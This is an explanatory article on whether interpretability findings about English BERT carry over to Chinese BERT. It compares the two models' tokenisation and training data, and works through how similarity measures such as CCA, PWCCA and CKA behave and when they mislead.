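# Whether analyses of a transformer's internals carry over to models trained on other languages or other data

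## English BERT, Chinese BERT and what it means for a finding to carry over

Researchers at Google introduced BERT, a neural network trained to fill gaps in text, in 2018. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that thousands of research papers cover aspects of its performance. In a smaller line of work, researchers try to find out what each part of the network does and where in it a given piece of information is located. Most of that work concerns the version trained on English. Whether its conclusions also hold for a model trained separately, on another language or on other data, depends a good deal on what exactly someone claims the two models share.

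A typical finding about English BERT is that it encodes how words combine into sentences mostly in its middle layers (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019, as cited in Zheng and Liu, 2023, *What does Chinese BERT learn about syntactic knowledge?*). A reader who works with Chinese text will want to know what causes this pattern. It might come from BERT's design, in which case any network built and trained the same way should show it. It might come from English, or from the particular books and articles in the training text. Or it might be specific to the weights, the numbers the model learned, from a single training run.

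Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a "model instance" by much the same ingredients: an architecture, a set of initial parameters and a training dataset. Changing any of these produces a different instance, and extending a claim from the old instance to the new one requires some argument. Sellam and colleagues draw a related distinction between an artifact (one released set of weights) and the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, they trained 25 new copies of English BERT that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text. Comparing these copies helps test whether a finding depends on one set of weights, but not whether it depends on English, since all 25 were trained on English text. Testing that requires a model trained on something else, and Google's Chinese BERT is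 a convenient choice. From here on, a finding "carries over" if it holds in the second model as well as in the one where it was first made.

### From text to activations

BERT's input is a sequence of tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, while a rarer one, such as "flightless", is split into "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. The network looks up a vector for each token, here a list of 768 numbers, and adds a vector for the token's position and another for which of two text segments it belongs to. Twelve layers then transform these vectors in turn. A token's vector after a given layer is its activation (or hidden state) at that layer, so a sentence of 20 tokens produces 240 activations, 20 for each layer.

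Information moves between tokens through attention heads, of which each layer has 12. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, describe the computation as follows. A head turns the vector of every token $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, using three separate linear maps. It then computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^T k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i^T k_l)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

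The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share that token $j$ contributes to the head's output for token $i$, and the weights for each token $i$ add up to 1. A head is said to "attend" from a verb $i$ to its object $j$ when $\alpha_{ij}$ is large. After attention, each layer passes every token's vector separately through a small feed-forward network.

All 144 heads have the same form, and training makes them different. The main training task is to predict hidden words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, choose 15% of the tokens at random and train the network to recover each from the text on both sides. If "hairy" is chosen in their example, "my dog is hairy", a special mask symbol replaces it 80% of the time, a random word (they give "apple") replaces it 10% of the time, and it stays unchanged the other 10%. They use this mixture so that any token might need predicting, which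 forces the network to keep a usable representation of every token. The network is trained at the same time to classify whether one passage followed another in the source text.

No one labels subjects or objects during BERT's training, so any grammar the model contains is a by-product of prediction. Clark and colleagues found this aspect of their results intriguing. BERT also differs from the GPT models, in which a token cannot attend to tokens on its right. Researchers call models like BERT encoders and models like GPT decoders.

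### What each method takes in and reports

To probe a model, a researcher runs labelled sentences through it, stores the activations from one layer, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from them. Repeating this for each layer gives an accuracy per layer. Zheng and Liu, for instance, probe Chinese BERT for the depth of a sentence's syntax tree and for whether two neighbouring tokens have been swapped. High accuracy shows that a classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Some of the accuracy may also come from what the probe itself learns. Clark and colleagues note that networks with mostly random weights do surprisingly well on some probing tasks, so they include one as a baseline.

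Head analysis needs no training, only the attention weights and a treebank, which is a collection of sentences that linguists have annotated with grammatical relations. Clark and colleagues treat each head as a classifier that, given a word, predicts whichever other word gets the most attention. They then count how often this is the grammatically related word. Their best head for direct objects is right 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed rule, which always picks the word two places to the left. No head does well at syntax in general. The best one is right 34.5% of the time over all relations, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word. The method describes an attention pattern, and as Trott points out about a similar measure, a pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence for what a head contributes to the model's predictions.

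Similarity analysis compares two models directly. It takes a table of activations from each model, with matching rows for matching inputs, and measures how alike the tables are, often as a single score. For an English and a Chinese model, the matching inputs have to be sentences and their translations. Since the tokens of a sentence and its translation do not line up one to one, researchers usually pool the token vectors first, for example by averaging them into one vector per sentence. Researchers do not have to decide in advance what to look for, but a score of 0.8 does not show whether the models represent syntax, topic or sentence length similarly.

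### The two released models

Google's release notes, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), list English and Chinese BERT-base with identical dimensions. The rest of the comparison looks less tidy.

| | English BERT-base | Chinese BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 12 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 12 |
| Numbers in each activation | 768 | 768 |
| Parameters, as Google lists them | 110 million | 110 million |
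| Vocabulary | 30,522 tokens (lower-cased version) | 21,128 tokens |
| Usual unit of text | word or piece of a word | single character |
| Training text | books (800 million words) and Wikipedia (2,500 million words) | Wikipedia, simplified and traditional script (about 0.4 billion tokens) |

Devlin and colleagues give the English corpus figures and round the vocabulary size to 30,000; Hugging Face, a company that distributes both models, gives the exact number in its documentation. The Chinese vocabulary size comes from Google's model card, *Bert-base-chinese*, and the corpus size from Zheng and Liu. The two corpus sizes are in different units, so the ratio of about eight to one is rough. If the Chinese tokens are characters, the gap in words is wider, because many Chinese words have two or more characters.

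Although their listed parameter counts match, English BERT and Chinese BERT can be the same size only in the layers above the vocabulary. Each token in either vocabulary takes 768 values, so the English vocabulary of 30,522 tokens has about 23.4 million parameters and the Chinese vocabulary of 21,128 has about 16.2 million. Rows with the same number in the two vocabulary tables also stand for unrelated tokens.

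The difference in units probably matters most. Chinese writing puts no spaces between words, and Google's tokeniser splits Chinese text into characters. *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT* (Cui, Che and colleagues, 2019) shows how this affects training. Its example sentence includes 模型 ("model") and 预测 ("predict"), each two characters and therefore two tokens. The original procedure masks the first character of each word and leaves the second visible.

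English words are sometimes split into several tokens too, but less often. This happens to about 8% of words in the newspaper text that Clark and colleagues used, whereas Chinese BERT splits every word longer than one character. Google's release notes describe the original prediction task as too easy for words in several pieces. By that reasoning, much of the Chinese model's training was easier than the English model's, or at least different. The Chinese model also has to work out which characters belong together, which spaces mostly show in English text. This could take up the early layers and push syntax into later ones, but it could equally require very little depth.

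So the comparison changes language, genre, amount of text, vocabulary and unit of text all at once, along with the chance events of training. The two models are still a better pair than most. Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2020), in *What the [MASK]?*, surveyed 30 BERT models for 18 languages and found that they differ in training data, tokeniser and sometimes architecture. The developers of some, including a Russian one, did not train from scratch but started from the weights of multilingual BERT (mBERT), a single model that Google trained on about a hundred languages. Such a model cannot serve as an independent second case. Similarities between English and Chinese inside mBERT likewise show how one model treats two languages, not whether a finding carries over between separately trained models.

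### What two models might share

"The finding carries over" can mean at least six things, and people who disagree about it are often talking about different ones.

The least demanding sense of carrying over is that the method works on both models. The head analysis of Clark and colleagues works on Chinese BERT, but only after Zheng and Liu adjust it. They merge characters into words using the treebank's word boundaries, adding up the attention to a word's characters and averaging the attention from them. They also ignore direction, so a link from verb to object counts the same as one from object to verb.

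A stronger claim, about information, is that both models contain the same kind of knowledge, for example that a classifier can recover which word depends on which from either one. A claim about depth adds a location. The finding about middle layers is a claim about depth, and Zheng and Liu make the corresponding claim for Chinese BERT, where most of the best heads for particular relations are in layers 5 to 9. Trott distinguishes absolute position (always layer 3) from relative position (always halfway up). The distinction makes no difference between two 12-layer models, but it matters when BERT is compared with a larger model.

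Claims about geometry concern the arrangement of activations as a whole. Suppose someone runs a thousand English sentences through English BERT and their translations through Chinese BERT. The claim would be that sentences close together in one model have translations close together in the other, and that all the distances and angles match, so that a rotation or reflection maps one set of points onto the other. The rotation or reflection is needed because the models were trained separately, so coordinate 300 in one has no particular relation to coordinate 300 in the other.

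Comparing functional roles means comparing components rather than activations. English BERT has a head that links direct objects to their verbs, and so does Chinese BERT. Zheng and Liu's best head for objects scores 74.6% on one treebank, compared with 28.4% for the best fixed position. This score isn't directly comparable to the English 86.8% because the scoring is looser and the texts are different. Trott says two components must at least have the same function to be called "the same". He adds that they might also match in other ways, such as when they appear in training and which other components they work with.

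The strongest claim is that the same numbered component plays the same role in both models. This is false for grammatical objects, where the English head is 8-10 (Clark and colleagues' notation for layer 8, head 10) and the Chinese head is 7-2.

*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, reports that two studies with different datasets and methods both found heads in English BERT that attend to objects. Their agreement is good evidence that the finding does not depend on one way of measuring, but it is not evidence that the finding holds for Chinese.

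### Why the stronger claims do not follow

The six claims run roughly from general to specific. Establishing an early one does not establish the rest, because each step from one claim to the next can fail, and for a different reason.

A method can identify a best head without finding any linguistic information. In Zheng and Liu's results for compound words in one Chinese treebank, the best head scores 90.3%, the same as always choosing the next word. A head that attends to the next word, whatever it is, would therefore do just as well.

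Even if both models contain the information, a relation might be recoverable at layer 3 in one and only at layer 9 in the other. The geometry of their representations may also differ. A probe that separates subjects from objects may need only one direction in a space of 768 dimensions, so two models can score the same on the probe and still arrange their sentences quite differently along the other dimensions.

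Two models with matching geometry can still differ in their components. Each layer combines the output of 12 heads with that of the feed-forward network, and many different combinations of these outputs give the same total. One model might have a single head that links verbs to objects, while another spreads that function over four. Two models can also each have a clear object head and still differ in their overall geometry. The levels in the list therefore don't strictly imply one another, and each has to be measured directly.

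The step from role to number fails for a reason that one can prove. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces a vector of 64 numbers for a token. The layer joins these into one vector of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix $W$. If $W_h$ is the block of columns in $W$ that meets head $h$, the result is

$$W_1 o^{(1)} + W_2 o^{(2)} + \dots + W_{12}\, o^{(12)},$$

and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swap heads 3 and 7, together with their blocks of $W$, and the model computes exactly what it did before. There are 12!, or about 479 million, ways to number the heads of a single layer, all of them equivalent. Training does not favour one either, because it starts by drawing the weights of every head from the same random distribution. Which slot ends up with the object head is an accident of that draw and of what follows. Trott accordingly calls a head's position within its layer arbitrary,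 even for two models with the same architecture and the same data.

A shared head number is no evidence that heads in two models have the same function. Head 8-11 in English BERT links determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy. If both papers count from one, head 8-11 in Chinese BERT is the best head in one treebank at linking conjuncts, as in "tea and coffee".

Layer numbers have a meaning that head numbers lack, because layer 8 works on the output of layer 7 and swapping them would change the computation. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether syntax sits at the same depth in English and Chinese BERT. But the answer may vary between training runs even within one language. Trott looked at nine training runs of Pythia-14M, a very small English decoder model, and found that the heads that attend to the previous token tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer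 4 in others.

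## How similarity measures compare two models

Coordinates do not correspond between separately trained models, so subtracting one model's vector for a sentence from the other's is useless. Researchers instead compare which sentences lie close together in each model and along which directions the sentences differ most. Several common measures turn this comparison into a number, and they can give conflicting results on the same data.

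### From sentences to two tables

A researcher runs the same $n$ inputs through both models, picks one layer from each, and reduces every input to a single vector per model. Stacking the vectors gives two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. For English and Chinese BERT, both tables have 768 columns, though most measures also accept tables of different widths. The researcher then centres each table by subtracting each column's average from its entries, and computes a score.

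Each similarity score compares one layer of one model with one layer of the other. BERT has 12 layers, plus the vectors that enter the first one (usually called "layer 0"), so a full comparison of two BERT models is a grid of 13 × 13 = 169 scores. If each layer of one model scores highest with the layer at the same depth in the other, that is evidence that the two models' layers correspond by depth.

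In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), the main source for the measure most researchers now use, Kornblith and colleagues assume that both networks process the same examples. This works for two English models. Researchers could also run Chinese BERT on English text, but the result would mostly show how a Chinese model handles foreign text.

So researchers require only that the inputs be paired, not identical. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) defines the comparison in these general terms, and a pair might be an image and its caption. *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (Del and Fishel, 2022) uses 10,000 parallel sentences for each pair of languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) takes parallel sentences from four collections, including FLORES-200, and runs them through the Goldfish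 models, which are small decoders each trained on a single language.

A translation matches a sentence less closely than an identical copy does, so a score may fall short of its maximum partly because of the translation rather than the models. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (Wu, 2022) helps to judge the size of this effect by comparing English sentences with English paraphrases, produced by translating the originals into French and back.

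### One vector per sentence

There are four usual ways of pooling token vectors into the rows of a table.

BERT puts a classification token, CLS, at the front of every input. During training, a classifier uses this token's vector to predict whether one passage followed another. First-token pooling keeps only this vector. The token can attend to the entire input, but its vector may capture only what the classifier needed. The method makes no sense for a decoder, whose first token cannot attend to later tokens.

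Mean pooling averages the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$ of all $T$ tokens. Position-weighted pooling also averages them, but gives later tokens more weight:

$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad \text{position-weighted: } \frac{\sum_{t} t\, h_t}{\sum_{t} t}.$$

In a sentence of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. This weighting suits decoders because only the later tokens have access to most of the sentence.

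Word-aligned pooling uses word vectors instead of sentence vectors. A separate program matches words in the translation to words in the original, and the researcher averages over the tokens within each word. Each row then represents a pair of words, such as "model" and 模型. This is useful for Chinese BERT, which splits 模型 into two characters, because averaging combines them before the comparison with an English word.

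The pooling method makes a large difference to the similarity score. Zhou and colleagues measured last-layer similarity on FLORES-200 for 36 pairs of Goldfish models, using the same sentences and formula each time. The average was 0.72 with mean pooling, 0.78 with position-weighted pooling and 0.38 with word-aligned pooling. The first two are probably higher because averaging over a sentence smooths out differences between individual words and leaves broad properties such as topic, which two models can more easily represent in similar ways. Scores from papers that use different pooling methods are therefore not comparable. According to Del and Fishel, pooling is also one reason why published results on mBERT conflict.

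### Correlating directions: CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Each row of $X$ describes one sentence, and each column lists one coordinate's values across all $n$ inputs. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compares layers using the columns. Each column is an $n$-dimensional vector, and a layer's columns together span a subspace. Two layers are alike if their subspaces overlap, even if different columns span them.

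Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures the overlap. Suppose both models register how long a sentence is, but each spreads this over hundreds of coordinates in its own way. A suitable weighted sum of the 768 coordinates would recover length from the English model, and a different weighted sum would recover it from the Chinese one. CCA searches for the two sets of weights, $w$ and $v$, whose sums correlate most strongly across the $n$ sentence pairs:

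$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v} \frac{\langle Xw,\, Yv\rangle}{\|Xw\|\,\|Yv\|}.$$

It then finds the next best pair of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones in its own model, and repeats this until the narrower table has no directions left. The result is $p$ correlations between 0 and 1, where $p$ is the number of columns in the narrower table. The usual score is their mean, $\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i$, though some researchers average the squares instead.

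No actual search is necessary. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, show that the correlations are the singular values of

$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\;\Sigma_{XY}\;\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2},$$

where $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ are the covariances of the coordinates within each model and $\Sigma_{XY}$ the covariances between the models. The two outer factors rescale each model so that it varies equally in every direction. A direction that accounts for half of a model's variance then counts no more than one that accounts for a thousandth of it.

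This is a problem if the small directions are mostly noise, and Raghu and colleagues found evidence that many are. In an image classifier with a layer of 512 neurons, 25 well-chosen directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first reduces each table separately to its largest directions of variation, keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then runs CCA on the reduced tables.

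Morcos and colleagues object that the mean still treats every remaining direction as equally important. They followed networks through training and found that many of the correlations kept changing after the network's performance had settled, which suggests that those directions did not matter to the task. In projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) they replace the mean with a weighted one:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|.$$

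Here $x_j$ is a column of $X$ and $h_i = Xw_i$ is the pattern over sentences given by the $i$-th direction, scaled to length 1. A direction gets a large weight if it resembles many of the original columns. Morcos and colleagues ran an artificial test in which they knew how much structure two networks shared. As they added noise dimensions, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the shared structure, while the weighted mean stayed nearly stable. A disadvantage of PWCCA for comparing languages is that the weights come from only one of the two tables, so the score from English to Chinese can differ from the score from Chinese to English.

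### Comparing sentences with sentences: RSA, CKA and nearest neighbours

Similarity measures compare two models without matching their directions. They calculate how similar each pair of sentences is within each model, then check whether the pattern of similarities is the same in both. If "The cat slept" is closer to "The dog slept" than to "Shares fell" in English BERT, the same should hold for the translations in Chinese BERT. For $n$ sentences, each model's similarities form an $n \times n$ matrix, so the two matrices have the same size even if one model uses 768 coordinates and the other 2,048.

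Neuroscientists popularized this approach as representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini set out in 2008 as a way to compare, for example, recordings from different brains. RSA takes the entries on one side of the diagonal of each model's similarity matrix, one for each pair of inputs, and correlates the two lists. RSA is a family of scores, because researchers can choose how to measure similarity within a model (dot product, cosine or correlation) and which correlation to use between the lists.

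Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) fixes these choices. With centred tables, let $K = XX^{T}$ and $L = YY^{T}$, so that the entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product between sentences $i$ and $j$ in the first model. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}} .$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers. It is 1 when the lists are proportional, and it cannot be negative for matrices of this kind.

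Kornblith and colleagues point out that the top of the fraction also equals $\|Y^{T}X\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared dot products between every column of $X$ and every column of $Y$. So comparing the models' similarities between sentences gives the same number as comparing their coordinates directly. Using $Y^{T}X$ also saves a lot of computing, because with 10,000 sentences $K$ has 100 million entries, while $Y^{T}X$ has about 590,000 for two BERT models.

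The same paper explains how CKA relates to CCA. Any table has principal directions $u_i$ (patterns over the sentences, each of length 1), and for each of them a number $\lambda_i$ that is proportional to the variance along it. Call these $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ in the second model. Then

$$\mathrm{CCA} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j} \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}},$$

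where the CCA score is the version with squared correlations. CKA is thus CCA with a weight on each pair of directions, and the weight is the product of their variances. SVCCA and PWCCA also try to give small directions less influence, but CKA does so symmetrically and without a cut-off.

All the scores so far depend on the full set of similarities, large and small. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the closest ones. For each input $i$, one finds its $k$ nearest neighbours in the first model, $\mathcal N^X_k(i)$, and in the second, $\mathcal N^Y_k(i)$, and counts how many are the same:

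$$s = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\,\mathcal N^X_k(i)\cap \mathcal N^Y_k(i)\,\bigr| .$$

A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both models, and a score of 0 means that no input has any neighbours in common. The score depends heavily on $k$. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that it approaches 1 as $k$ approaches the number of inputs, however different the models are. With $k = 10$ and 1,024 inputs, random neighbours would overlap by about 1%, so even a seemingly low score of 0.1 is about ten times chance.

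*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which made this measure popular, used it because early attempts with CKA had shown only a very weak trend towards alignment, even among models of the same kind. CKA seemed too strict, and for some purposes it may well be. But if researchers choose a measure after another one has failed to show the effect, readers should want to see the results from both measures.

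### Which changes leave a score alone

Every similarity measure is unaffected by some differences between models. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists these invariances for about thirty measures. The table draws on that list and a shorter one from Kornblith and colleagues. In the table, "rotation" includes reflection, and an invertible linear map can also stretch or shear without completely flattening any dimension.

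| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| SVCCA | unchanged | unchanged | can change, unless the same directions survive the 99% cut |
| PWCCA | can change | unchanged | can change |
| RSA with cosines | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | unchanged | unchanged | can change |

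Surprisingly, PWCCA is not invariant to rotation, because its weights $\alpha_i$ sum absolute values over individual coordinates, and rotating the axes changes those values. RSA is not invariant either if it measures the similarity of two activations by their correlation, because correlation subtracts each vector's average over its own coordinates, which rotation also changes.

Researchers disagree about the last column. Raghu and colleagues want a score that does not change under any invertible linear map, because the next layer starts by multiplying the activations $X$ by a weight matrix $W$. Replacing $X$ by $XA$ and $W$ by $A^{-1}W$ would leave the output the same, so the difference between $X$ and $XA$ seems not to matter.

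Kornblith and colleagues accept the algebra but reply that training also matters, and that it is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the most variance. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar high-variance directions, so the amount of variance along each direction carries information about what the networks have in common. BERT gives another reason to agree with them, because each layer adds its output to its input and then normalises the sum, and the next layer's weights cannot in general undo a stretch that passes through this step.

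Which measure is relevant depends on the kind of finding that is meant to carry over. A linear probe can compensate for any invertible linear map by learning different weights. CCA is also unaffected by such maps, so it is the closest match for claims about information, or at least about information that a linear classifier can reach. CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap are relevant to claims about geometry.

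### Four sentences, worked through

A small example shows how the measures differ. Suppose model X gives four sentences the vectors $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Both columns already average zero. The dot products are

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Sentences 1 and 2 are opposites, as are sentences 3 and 4, and all other pairs are unrelated. The squares of the entries add up to 8.

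Now let model Y give the same sentences the vectors of X rotated by 90 degrees: $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. No sentence has the same vector in both models, and the first coordinate of X has a correlation of zero with the first coordinate of Y. But every dot product is the same as before, so $L = K$ and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{8}{\sqrt 8\,\sqrt 8} = 1.$$

A comparison coordinate by coordinate would have found nothing in common here.

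Next, keep the rotated vectors but swap the pairing of sentences 1 and 3, as if someone had mixed up two translations. In Y, sentence 1 is now the opposite of sentence 4, and 2 is the opposite of 3:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&-1\\0&1&-1&0\\0&-1&1&0\\-1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries of $L$ still sum to 8. The products of matching entries in $K$ and $L$ sum to 4, so CKA is $4/8 = 0.5$. Neither cloud of points has changed, so the entire drop comes from the pairing. CKA therefore needs parallel sentences that are correctly paired.

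The remaining 0.5 comes entirely from the diagonal, where each sentence is compared with itself. Off the diagonal, the models have no pair of opposites in common. There are 24 ways to pair up the two sets of four vectors, of which 8 give a CKA of 1 and 16 give 0.5, so random pairing averages 0.67 and never scores below 0.5. With more sentences and more dimensions, the floor is usually lower but still above zero, so a CKA score means little without the scores from random pairing for comparison.

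For the third case, return to the original pairing and let Y be X with its second axis stretched threefold: $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,3)$, $(0,-3)$. The principal directions are the same in both models, with $\lambda = (2, 2)$ for X and $\mu = (2, 18)$ for Y. The weighted formula gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 18}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{2^2+18^2}} = \frac{40}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{328}} \approx 0.78 .$$

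CCA stays at 1 because each column of Y is a multiple of a column of X and so correlates with it perfectly. A linear probe could extract from Y anything it could extract from X. But the distances differ. In X, sentences 3 and 4 are as far apart as sentences 1 and 2, while in Y they are three times as far apart. The right score depends on whether the claim is about the information in the representations or about their geometry.

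The other measures can go through the same three cases:

| Measure | Rotated | Rotated, 1 and 3 swapped | Second axis tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| RSA (dot products, Pearson correlation) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

RSA leaves out the diagonal, so the same mismatch that gives +0.5 under CKA gives −0.5 under RSA. Stretching the second axis further lowers CKA towards 0.71 but no further, even when the first axis is tiny by comparison. At a tenfold stretch, the second axis accounts for just over 99% of the variance in Y, so SVCCA discards the first axis and bases its score on a single pair of directions.

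Two routine preparation steps, centring and scaling, also affect these numbers. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of every vector in the swapped case, without then centring, raises CKA from 0.5 to 0.985. The shift makes all the dot products large and positive, which is enough to make the two matrices look alike. Some researchers also scale every vector to length 1 before comparing, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) does. In the stretched example, this would turn $(0,3)$ back into $(0,1)$, and every score in the last column would be 1.

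### Why CCA needs so many inputs

CCA's flexibility becomes a problem when there are few inputs. It chooses 768 weights for each model, so with only 500 sentences it can produce any list of 500 numbers from either model. It can therefore produce the same list from both, which gives a correlation of 1 whatever the models have learned.

Kornblith and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two tables $X$ and $Y$ have full rank and no more rows than columns. Adding suitable rows to each gives square, invertible tables $X'$ and $Y'$. If $A = X'^{-1}Y'$, then $X'A = Y'$ and therefore $XA = Y$. Any measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps, including CCA, must then rate $X$ and $Y$ as equally similar to any third table, even if $Y$ contains only random numbers. PWCCA lacks this invariance but has a similar problem, because it is a weighted average of the CCA correlations,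 which all equal one in this case.

CCA scores can still be inflated when there are more sentences than dimensions. In the swapped example, the two canonical correlations are 1 and 0. The 1 was inevitable because centring leaves the four sentences with three free dimensions, and two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share a line. By the same reasoning, two BERT models compared on 1,000 sentences have at least 768 + 768 − 999 = 537 perfect correlations out of 768, so their mean CCA score is at least about 0.70. For two unrelated random tables, the expected mean of the squared correlations is 768/999, or about 0.77, with 1,000 sentences, and about 0.08 with 10,000.

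CKA does not saturate in this way because it cannot rescale directions freely, although it too can come out too high for wide models. This was Kornblith and colleagues' main argument for CKA, and they backed it with a test. They trained ten copies of a small image network from different random starting weights, then checked whether each layer in one copy was most similar to the layer in the same position in another. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for PWCCA. The figure for CCA was 1.4% when they averaged the correlations and 10.6% when they averaged the squared correlations.

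This result comes from convolutional networks, whose layers can be very wide, though researchers often cite it as a general reason to prefer CKA. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens as inputs, and every measure did reasonably well. CCA with squared correlations found the right layer between 88% and 95% of the time, depending on where in the layer they read the activations. Linear CKA ranged from 74% to 96% and did worse than CCA at three of the four points. So for models like BERT, with enough sentences, the test gives no strong reason to trust CKA over CCA, and the choice depends on whether scale should count.

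### Reading a score

Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, used CKA to compare BERT models trained separately on different languages, and Zhou and colleagues used it for Goldfish. Zhou and colleagues' average score of 0.78 is the cosine similarity between two sets of dot products, those between sentence vectors in one model and those between the vectors of their translations in the other, after position-weighted pooling and centring. It does not mean that the models share 78% of their information or directions.

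Zhou and colleagues note that CKA can show that two spaces are alignable but doesn't identify the map between them, which researchers have to fit separately, for instance as a Procrustes rotation. CKA also doesn't establish whether the models behave alike. Klabunde and colleagues explain that two models can produce similar outputs from dissimilar activations, and different outputs from similar activations. A high CKA between English and Chinese BERT therefore supports only the claim that the two models arrange the tested sentences alike, to the degree the score indicates, disregarding rotation, uniform scaling and a constant shift.

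## When similarity scores mislead and which controls help

Two groups of researchers ran parallel sentences through multilingual BERT, computed a standard similarity score between languages, and came to opposite conclusions. Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, found that sentences and their translations become less similar from layer to layer. Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that similarity increases up to the middle layers.

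Singh and colleagues ran mBERT on 15,000 examples from XNLI, a multilingual dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only the CLS vectors and compared them across languages with PWCCA. Similarity was highest near the input and fell steadily through the layers, apart from a jump at the last one. Since pretraining had prepared the CLS token for a somewhat different task, they fine-tuned the model on XNLI and measured again, and similarity still fell with depth. They also clustered the languages by their similarity scores, which produced a tree close to linguists' family tree of the languages. They concluded that mBERT separates languages instead of developing an interlingua, a common representation of meaning.

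Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, noted that Muller and colleagues had used CKA instead of PWCCA, and mean pooling instead of the CLS vector. They tested both pooling methods with three measures (PWCCA, SVCCA and CKA), using 10,000 sentences for each of five languages paired with English. Similarity fell with depth in only one of the six combinations, PWCCA on CLS vectors. When either the measure or the pooling method was changed, similarity rose with depth instead, though less strongly for PWCCA on mean-pooled vectors.

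A five-to-one majority doesn't settle which combination is right, so Del and Fishel added a more direct test. For each English sentence, they found the closest of the 10,000 sentences in the other language and counted how often it was the translation. With CLS vectors, accuracy was almost zero up to layer 4, where Singh and colleagues had found the languages most alike. In those layers, the CLS vectors of random sentence pairs had cosines close to 1, just like those of translations. At layer 0, the CLS vector is identical for every sentence because it is a sum of fixed token, position and segment vectors. A few layers later it still contains little information about the sentence, but similarity measures ignore overall scale, so they still score the small variation that remains. Del and Fishel do not explain why PWCCA scores in particular decline with depth as a result.

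In their later paper, Del and Fishel found a case where CKA was the misleading measure. They trained three versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian text, changing only how the layers normalise their activations. After fine-tuning on English XNLI, all three versions had similar accuracy in French (72%) and Bulgarian (70% to 72%). But in one version, called Normformer, CKA between languages dropped to around zero at layer 6 and stayed there. A second training run gave the same result. In those layers, the closest French sentence was still the correct translation more than half the time, and PWCCA and SVCCA scores were about 0.5 to 0.8.

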